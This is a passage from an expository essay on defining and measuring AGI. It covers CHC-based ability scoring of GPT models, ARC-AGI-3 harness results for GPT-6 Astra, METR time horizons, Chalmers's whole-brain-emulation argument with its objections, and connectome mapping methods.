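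The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span, the number of items a person can repeat after hearing them once. These belong to broad abilities in the middle level, such as visual processing or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a November 2026 paper, lists 16 broad abilities. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do at least slightly better on the others.

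Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at differences between people, so it can miss an ability that everyone has to about the same degree. Nearly every adult knows that a dropped glass will probably break, so a psychologist would learn little about how people differ by asking about it. Lenat's staff wrote down this kind of knowledge for Cyc.

### The ten abilities and how they are tested

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's more than thirty co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, and Gary Marcus. It scores ten abilities at 10 points each and leaves out six physical or sensory ones, including touch, smell and coordination, so a machine loses no points for lacking those.

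| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
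| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

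Most points depend on passing a threshold. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the candidate completes a pattern of shapes, a machine below the human median gets nothing. It gets one point from the median up to the 90th percentile and two points above that. It takes the test once with pictures and once with descriptions in words, and GPT-5 earned two of the four available points. A machine earns four points for not inventing facts if its error rate is below 5% on a set of short factual questions, without access to the web, and none otherwise. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of these questions, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article co-written by one of the definition's authors.

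The memory storage tests take place in a new session, after the machine has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, with external tools switched off. The machine might have to recall a phone number, match faces with names, or apply a procedure somebody taught it earlier. GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed every part. Their parameters stop changing when training ends, so a conversation does not change the network.

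Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than fixing a set of questions. They expect people to grade machines by hand and sometimes disagree about the grades. As of August 2026, the definition's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no newer model had an official score.

### What the total can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a machine with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage, which would score 9 × 10 + 0 = 90%. Such a machine could pass a law exam on Monday but would not remember on Wednesday which client it was working for. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, but their total is a simple sum, so high scores in some abilities make up for low scores in others.

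Other averages penalise weak parts more heavily. If *x₁* to *x₁₀* are the scores for the ten abilities, as fractions of full marks, the generalised mean is

*M = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)*

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero.

| Machine | *p* = 1 | *p* = ½ | Geometric mean |
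|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| Perfect in nine abilities, zero in one | 90% | 81% | 0% |
| 60% in every ability | 60% | 60% | 60% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the results for a range of values of *p* and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. However, penalising every zero also gives wrong results. A deaf person would score zero for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, although deafness does not prevent general intelligence. The importance of a missing ability depends on which one it is and whether others can replace it, and no average can take that into account.

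A machine's total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its abilities from CHC theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. On that scale, a machine with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend publishing a machine's ten scores as well as the total.

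### Tests designed for people

A test item can measure one thing in a person and another in a machine. Reversing a list of numbers is hard for people because they have to hold the list in mind. A language model has the list in its context, the text it can consult while answering. Even GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text, and Centaur can repeat 256 digits for the same reason.

Raven's matrices test reasoning in people because people can see the shapes without effort. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems in words. In a similar puzzle, enlarging the grid made models do much worse, although a person would hardly notice the change. In both cases the models probably failed to perceive the puzzle correctly, so the test measured their perception rather than their reasoning.

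Short tests are useful for people largely because human abilities are correlated. A person's score on an hour of reasoning problems helps predict how they will cope with a job that the test didn't cover. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for machines, so they gave reasoning no more weight than anything else. That is a fair way to set the weights, but the same uncertainty makes a high score weaker evidence about a machine's untested abilities than about a person's. Companies may also train models on questions like those in the tests, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to rephrase questions or use new ones.

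*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with using a theory that wasn't created to judge AI. But the researchers who proposed the definition had to choose how to adapt the tests, what memory a machine may use and how to combine the results. They also do not say whether a machine that acts only when prompted could qualify.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed its own list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also starts from psychology and neuroscience and has ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing how well one is thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The plan is to give machines and a representative sample of people the same tasks and see where each machine falls in the human range. This would replace thresholds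 such as 85% with direct comparisons, but it would not ensure that a task measures the same ability in machines and people. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition to build the tests, so the framework did not yet rank machines.

The two lists only partly overlap. Google DeepMind's list has no separate entries for mathematics or general knowledge. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has none for metacognition or social skills, which they test as parts of other abilities. This difference is some evidence that general intelligence does not divide into one natural set of parts.

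### Whether the abilities add up

A machine could earn points for each ability on a list even if its abilities didn't work together. For example, a company could put a speech recogniser, a calculator, an image generator and a chess program behind one screen, though none could use another's results. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R were attempts to integrate separate abilities in one system.

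Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the abilities on their list depend on one another and that many of the tests combine them. To answer questions about a three-hour film, for example, a machine must see, hear and remember. The bundle of programs would fail that test, so the objection does not defeat the definition. But the tests combine only a few abilities for a few hours at most, while a job may require nearly all of them for months.

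A machine can also get a good result by using a workaround, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A model that cannot store new memories can reread a whole conversation or company codebase each time it answers. A model with unreliable recall can search the web. They argue that rereading requires too much computation and becomes unwieldy over weeks of work, and that searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience. Their rules about new sessions and external tools block the simplest workarounds.

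People use workarounds too, and we don't consider accountants less capable for keeping notes. If a workaround does everything the missing ability would do, it should probably count. The objection is serious only where the workaround fails, so researchers need to test it on the long tasks where it is most likely to fail.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a machine can learn something unfamiliar. The machine must explore a simple game without instructions, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them.

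In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than any earlier model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The table gives the score and the cost of the run, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four settings for how much the model reasons.

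| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, so many of its failures on the Standard harness seem to come from losing its earlier reasoning rather than failing to understand the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the official harness understated its models' performance. People do not forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. Some news reports compared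 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more trial and error than people, even when they won. Astra also developed a shorthand for recording each game's objects, rules and plans. It worked out the rules while playing, without needing staff to write them by hand as Cyc did.

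### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and a limited format, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Winning them shows that a machine can learn skills of this kind efficiently, which is much less than being able to learn any skill a human can. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, with which Astra earned no more than a third of the marks.

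Others were less cautious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

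OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do most economically valuable work better than people. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure a mind's abilities instead of its effect on the economy, so a machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

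### Mathematics, computer work and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

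This progress would add nothing to Astra's score on the ability list, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and the list awards no points for ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. The task on the list closest to ARC-AGI-3 is adaptation, in which the candidate must notice that a hidden rule for sorting cards has changed. That task is worth only one point, so a machine can improve greatly while its total score hardly changes.

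Astra was less impressive at ordinary computer work. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows. A model with a 72.6% chance of completing each task, independently of the others, would complete three in a row only 38% of the time.

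The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It gave only a minimum because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The earlier figures are also uncertain, since a correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

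A model with a time horizon of 16 hours, or two days' work, would fail half of the tasks of that length, so it could not reliably do them unsupervised. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is *0.5^(t/16)*. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real tasks will not follow this formula exactly, especially where a model can notice and correct its mistakes. But an employer who needs 99% reliability should expect a far shorter horizon than the published one.

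### New situations and lasting memory

These results are good evidence for the learned version of the encoding route. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed, without anyone copying a brain. This counts against Zanichelli and colleagues' prediction that simulations tend to fail outside their training data, at least as a general rule. However, the games are much simpler than most new situations outside a computer.

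The results provide little evidence about continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary research and engineering would close nearly all of GPT-5's gaps, including those in vision and hearing, but that continual learning needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. ARC-AGI-3 does not test continual learning, because a model can win a game without remembering anything about it a week later.

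Hendrycks and colleagues suggest attaching a small module to the network and adjusting it as the machine gains experience. Binz and colleagues made Centaur from Llama in a similar way, but they adjusted the module only once. A machine that kept learning would also have to avoid overwriting what it had already learned, a common problem when neural networks train on one task after another.

The machine could instead keep written notes and read them at the start of each session. Notes can hold a client's preferences or the steps of a procedure, which may be enough for much office work. They are less suited to tacit skills such as riding a bicycle. To test how much a machine can learn this way, researchers could give it an unfamiliar job for several months and measure whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

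## Would a copied brain be a general intelligence?

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which every healthy human brain does all day. A program that copied a brain closely enough should also be able to do this, along with anything else people can do, including things psychologists haven't listed. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out this reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they think is false.

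### The emulation argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly AGI. His argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from creating intelligent systems when they are able to, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

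Chalmers supports the first premise by noting that every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. For the second, he argues that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and that simulating a machine's smallest parts closely enough amounts to emulating the machine. The third premise follows largely from definitions, because an emulation approximately reproduces the brain's behaviour and Chalmers chooses to measure intelligence by behaviour alone.

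The reasoning for the second premise shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. Chalmers bases his timing on the general progress of science. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he offers estimates that he admits are not science. He guesses that researchers will be able to simulate single cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by 2100. He allows another century for the remaining detail inside neurons and the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

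### Whether a brain does anything a computer cannot

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), argued that human thought goes beyond computation. They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It covers any set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction. For each such set, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that means, in effect, "These rules cannot prove this statement." The rules cannot prove it, so it is true, and a mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that. Penrose concluded that the mathematician is not following those rules, or any other rules that a computer could follow.

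The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that if the rules never lead to a contradiction, the statement is true. A computer can prove this conditional claim too. The rules that describe a whole human brain would be far too long for anyone to check for contradictions, and people often contradict themselves. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't show that people can do anything computers can't.

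Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer can calculate. A conventional computer can calculate the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, though often very slowly, so he suggested that a future theory of quantum gravity would contain such a process. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states they had in mind would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. Hameroff and his colleagues calculated much longer lifetimes, but nobody has shown that neurons use such states to think.

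Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism. If it uses some exotic quantum process, engineers might build a device that uses the same one. This reply supports the conclusion that there will be AI, but not the plan of copying a brain into software, because the device would be special hardware. Chalmers answers Dreyfus in a similar way. A brain may work without following rules about symbols and still consist of neurons that a computer can model.

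A more radical objection is that part of the mind is not physical and acts on the brain from outside. Chalmers thinks consciousness may be non-physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way nobody could emulate, though he does not consider the matter settled. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that emulation could test such assumptions. If a model correctly reproduced every known part of a brain and still behaved quite differently, that would be evidence that something was missing.

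### Eleven levels of detail

Simulating every particle in a brain is far beyond any computer, so a practical emulation has to leave out some detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list that John Fiala presented at their workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Mental functions, as in conventional AI |
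| 2. Brain regions | Each region's function and its links to other regions |
| 3. Neuron populations | Activity of neurons or groups, averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking network | The spikes of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell, and the effects of neuromodulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of signalling chemicals and products of metabolism |
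| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these complexes are in the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Ion channels, which first appear at level 5, are pores that let electrically charged atoms in and out of a cell.

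A builder needs less understanding and more computing power at each level down the list. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, whereas nobody can write down everything a region of the cortex does. A low-level model also needs an enormous number of simple facts, such as the positions of molecules, while a high-level one needs fewer but much more complicated facts.

Sandberg and Bostrom claim that builders need to understand only the brain's parts and their interactions, a view they call "non-organicism". For the claim to be useful, there must be a level at which scientists understand the parts well enough and a computer can run the whole model. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants put that level between 4 and 6. Two thought a simpler model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Later emulations could be simpler once builders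 had learned what they could omit. The minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues defined uses point neurons, which puts it at about level 4.

The poll is weak evidence for any particular level because it had few respondents, many of them already interested in emulation. Experiments on living neurons and brain models are better evidence.

### Scale separation

A brain emulation can leave out the lower levels only if their details can be summarised. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Two scales are separate if the larger or slower process does not depend on the details of the smaller or faster one.

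Computers have this property by design. The voltage in a circuit wavers constantly, but the circuit treats anything above one threshold as a 1 and anything below another as a 0. A program that imitates an old games console can therefore reproduce the ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents. Lasers have it too, since physicists can predict how patterns of light grow and fade inside them without following each atom. But in a turbulent fluid, eddies of all sizes affect one another, and nobody can predict the large ones exactly without calculating the small ones.

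Emulation requires at least one such cut-off somewhere between the atom and the whole brain. It might be at the synapse, where a simple rule for how strongly a signal gets through could replace the chemistry, or lower, where a model could track the concentrations of molecules instead of each molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could treat a whole column of neighbouring neurons as one unit. They accept that whole brain emulation is not feasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

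Some evidence helps narrow down where the cut-off could be. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht reported that rats could learn to respond when an electrode stimulated a single neuron in their cortex. A model that averages over groups of neurons would not capture this effect. But molecules in a warm cell jostle constantly, and neurons replace most of their proteins within weeks, yet people keep memories for decades. A brain that depended on the exact position of every molecule could hardly work. A cut-off therefore probably exists, but the range between single neurons and single molecules covers most of the roadmap's levels.

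### Complex systems and mathematical models

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that anyone can model a brain well enough at any level. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out and criticises the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Its main steps are:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
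2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems in this way.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith give several reasons for the third step. A complex system's next state may depend on its whole history instead of its last one or two states. Averaging its behaviour over time loses information, so a sample of past behaviour is a poor guide to the future. Small errors in a model also grow exponentially. Landgrebe and Smith regard turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems, but physicists still cannot calculate it exactly.

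Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replies that "cannot" may mean either that nobody knows a suitable method or that no such method could exist. Mathematicians have proved claims of the second kind, such as Turing's result that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith say that their result is also a mathematical impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof. Their evidence is that known methods fail and that eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman doubted there would be better ones.

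They also require more accuracy than AGI needs. Rapaport argues that a machine only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability, and that people get by with incomplete models of the world. An emulation with exponentially growing errors could diverge from the original brain and still think sensibly, just as a weather model still produces realistic storms after it stops matching the real weather.

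Landgrebe and Smith's first step is also doubtful. Rapaport compares their argument to claiming that a ladder is the only way to the moon and that no ladder is long enough. Even if nobody can emulate a brain, another method may produce AGI. His reply refutes the claim that AGI is impossible, but it leaves part of the objection to emulation unanswered. If the brain resembles turbulence at the scales that matter for thought, a model at level 4 or 5 will leave out something essential. A copy might still be useful despite that omission, since engineers design pumps and pipelines with approximate models of turbulence.

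### Whether wiring is enough

Mandelbaum (2022) notes in *Everything and More* that a connectome omits serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons respond, although enthusiasts for emulation often write as if a connectome would be enough to reproduce a mind. These chemicals can silence a whole circuit or make a neuron fire in bursts instead of steadily. In *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering the wiring.

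Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thinks this leaves two possibilities. A mind may still depend only on what its parts do, but the important parts may be smaller than neurons. Builders would then have to measure and understand far more than wiring, and if they needed every molecule, emulation would be impossible for a very long time. Alternatively, the living material itself may matter, at least for consciousness, in which case software cannot reproduce the whole mind.

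This is a strong objection to the idea that running a connectome alone would produce a person. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose level 5 includes the effects of neuromodulation and whose level 6 includes chemical concentrations. The examples also don't suggest that an emulation needs every molecule. A drug works by changing how much of a chemical reaches its receptors, and the exact path of each molecule makes no difference. But Mandelbaum is right that each more detailed level delays emulation, because it adds things to measure.

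An emulation would also have to get its hormone levels from a model of the body. Testosterone, for example, affects aggression but comes mostly from outside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that builders need to simulate only some parts of the body. Mandelbaum agrees that adding a body and surroundings would be a small problem for anyone who could already copy a brain.

### Intelligent behaviour, consciousness and identity

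Sandberg and Bostrom also list what an emulation project might achieve. The later entries cover three questions that people often treat as one: whether the copy acts intelligently, whether it is conscious, and whether it is the same person as the original.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale and how they interact |
| 1b. Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
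| 2. Brain database | A record matching the scan to the parts list |
| 3. Functional emulation | Basic brain activity, such as that of deep sleep or waking |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5. Individual emulation | Closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role | The ability to do all the tasks of some human job |
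| 6b. Mind | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity | A continuation of the original person |

An emulation that met criterion 4 would be an AGI, even if it failed 6b and 6c. Criterion 3 is much too weak, since a model could meet it by showing the slow waves of deep sleep and never doing anything else. Whether meeting criterion 6a is enough depends on the job, because some jobs require only a narrow set of skills.

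John Searle's objection concerns understanding and consciousness. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. To apply this to brain emulation, he then imagined the man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. In his view, neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which the man is only one part.

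More recent biological views also tie consciousness to living or physical material. Ned Block suggests that it may depend on how neurons combine electrical and chemical signals. Anil Seth argued in 2025 that it may depend on being alive, since a brain's main task is to regulate a living body. On such views, even a perfect emulation might feel nothing.

Chalmers defends the opposite view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final, wholly artificial brain is not conscious, consciousness must have either vanished with a single neuron, which seems very unlikely, or faded gradually. If it faded, at some stage the person would hardly see any colour but would sincerely insist that everything looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it more plausible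 that the person stays conscious throughout. A defender of a biological view can accept that people might be this wrong about their own experience, or deny that any chip could do everything a living neuron does.

Personal identity is a separate problem, because a conscious copy might still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines scanning a man named Dave without harming him, then running the copy on a computer. Most people would say that the original is still Dave and the copy is not. Destroying the original would not obviously turn the copy into Dave. But if surgeons replaced 1% of his brain each month for 100 months, Dave would seem to have survived. A 2009 survey asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies.

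These questions matter to anyone who hopes to live on in a computer or must decide whether switching off an emulation is wrong. They do not bear directly on AGI, which people define by what a machine can do. In Searle's example, the answers in Chinese are perfect. Fabiano, in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, suggests that the most debated premise may be that an emulation could be conscious or that intelligence does not require consciousness. An engineer who wants AGI needs only the second half to be true.

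Mandelbaum gives a reason to doubt even that half. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires. Without desires, it would have no reason to do anything, so even a billion copies would solve no problems. On many theories it would also lack beliefs, because a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action.

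Under Mandelbaum's argument, consciousness could matter indirectly, but it would not be a separate test for AGI. A copy without feelings would fail criterion 4 if feelings affect what people do, because it would behave differently from a person, perhaps by sitting idle. If a copy studies, argues and works as a person would, whatever it lacks has not affected its general intelligence.

### An existence proof and its limits

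If the emulation argument is sound, software can have general intelligence, because a sufficiently accurate model of a human brain would have it. But nobody has yet tested the argument by running such a model, and its second premise depends on facts about the brain that scientists have not established.

The intractability theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not directly apply to emulation, because the builder measures the brain's mechanism instead of inferring it from behaviour. However, measuring and simulating 86 billion neurons may be just as hard in practice.

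The argument also doesn't show which route is easiest. In 2010, Chalmers doubted that hand-written programs would succeed, but did not rule out machine learning or artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the best ones survive. His second argument for AI is that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it faster by design. In his reply to the commentaries, he gives this argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They point out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still look back on a history in which it had evolved.

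Past a certain point, making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more capable, because a more accurate copy of an average person is still an average person. Chalmers contrasts this with learning, where a better algorithm or more training usually produces a more capable system. Emulations might exceed human ability if they were run on faster hardware, run in large groups or modified, but modifying them would require some of the understanding of the brain that copying was meant to make unnecessary.

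In the undated essay *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler uses the same aircraft comparison as Goertzel to argue that copying the brain is the hard way to build intelligence. Birds showed that flight was possible, but they did not supply the details engineers used. A supporter of emulation can answer that the pioneers of flight had a theory of lift, and that Otto Lilienthal studied birds' wings closely before building his gliders. Without a comparable theory of intelligence, it may be safer to copy something that works. Tyler's view has held up better so far, because developers built language models without copying a brain or agreeing on a theory of intelligence. But aircraft still cannot perch on a branch or find their own food, and machines built without copying a brain may similarly lack some of the brain's abilities.

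Tyler also rejects the comparison between emulating a brain and running old software on a new computer. A games console is simple to imitate because nearly all the complexity is in the games. In a brain, much of the complexity is in the cells, and there is no clear division between hardware and program. This is a fair warning that modelling the parts will take a lot of work. It does not show that the work is impossible, because Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly require an understanding of those parts.

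Tyler thinks investors have little reason to pay for a technology that does nothing useful until it works. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a brain database and partial emulations to be valuable for research long before anyone emulates a whole brain. That may keep neuroscientists working on the problem, but it is a much weaker incentive than the income companies already earn from language models. Lack of interest, one of Chalmers's defeaters, is therefore a serious possibility, especially if someone reaches AGI by another route first.

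## Mapping a brain's wiring and chemistry

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for emulating a brain starts with recording its parts and how they connect. Researchers can now do this for a fruit fly's brain. They have imaged about 0.2% of a mouse brain in the same detail, and less than a millionth of a human brain.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

A useful map must show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gaps at synapses, which are 20 to 30 nanometres across. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this requires voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 20 nanometres, a map of a whole human brain would contain about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels.

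Making a map takes six steps:

1. Researchers fill the brain with chemicals that lock its structure in place, then remove it from the skull.
2. They stain the tissue so that the outlines of cells show up, and either cut it into thin slices or make it swell.
3. Microscopes photograph the tissue layer by layer.
4. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next.
5. People, with help from software, correct the mistakes in the tracing. This is proofreading.
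6. Software finds the synapses and works out which neurons each one joins.

Tracing is difficult because neurons are long and thin. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. Software that lost a fibre once in every 100,000 images on average would still fail to follow about 39% of such fibres to the end.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* distinguishes two kinds of tracing error: false splits, which leave out part of a neuron so that the map misses real connections, and false merges, which attach a piece of another neuron and so add connections that the brain does not have.

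The people who mapped the roundworm *C. elegans* did all the tracing by hand. Gerry Rubin, a biologist who was a student at their Cambridge laboratory in 1971, recalls the project in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. The group had bought a giant computer, but realised after about two years that it was not nearly powerful enough, so they printed the images and followed each neuron with coloured markers. Their map, which combined images of several worms, came out in 1986.

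### Electron microscopes

A light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so it cannot show the wiring of untreated tissue. Electron microscopes use a beam of electrons instead of light and can show details smaller than a nanometre. The tissue is stained with heavy metals to make the cell membranes stand out. However, each image covers only a thin layer of tissue.

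Some laboratories cut the brain into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Others photograph the surface of a block, strip off 5 to 20 nanometres with a beam of ions, and photograph the new surface. The ion beam gives finer detail in depth, but it is slow. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) used the ion-beam method to map the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would need about 90 years for a full cubic millimetre.

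Newer electron microscopes relieve this bottleneck by splitting the beam into as many as 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such a machine can average up to 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. Twenty of them could image a mouse brain in about four years. The machines are scarce, and an advanced one can cost as much as $10 million.

### Expansion microscopy and LICONN

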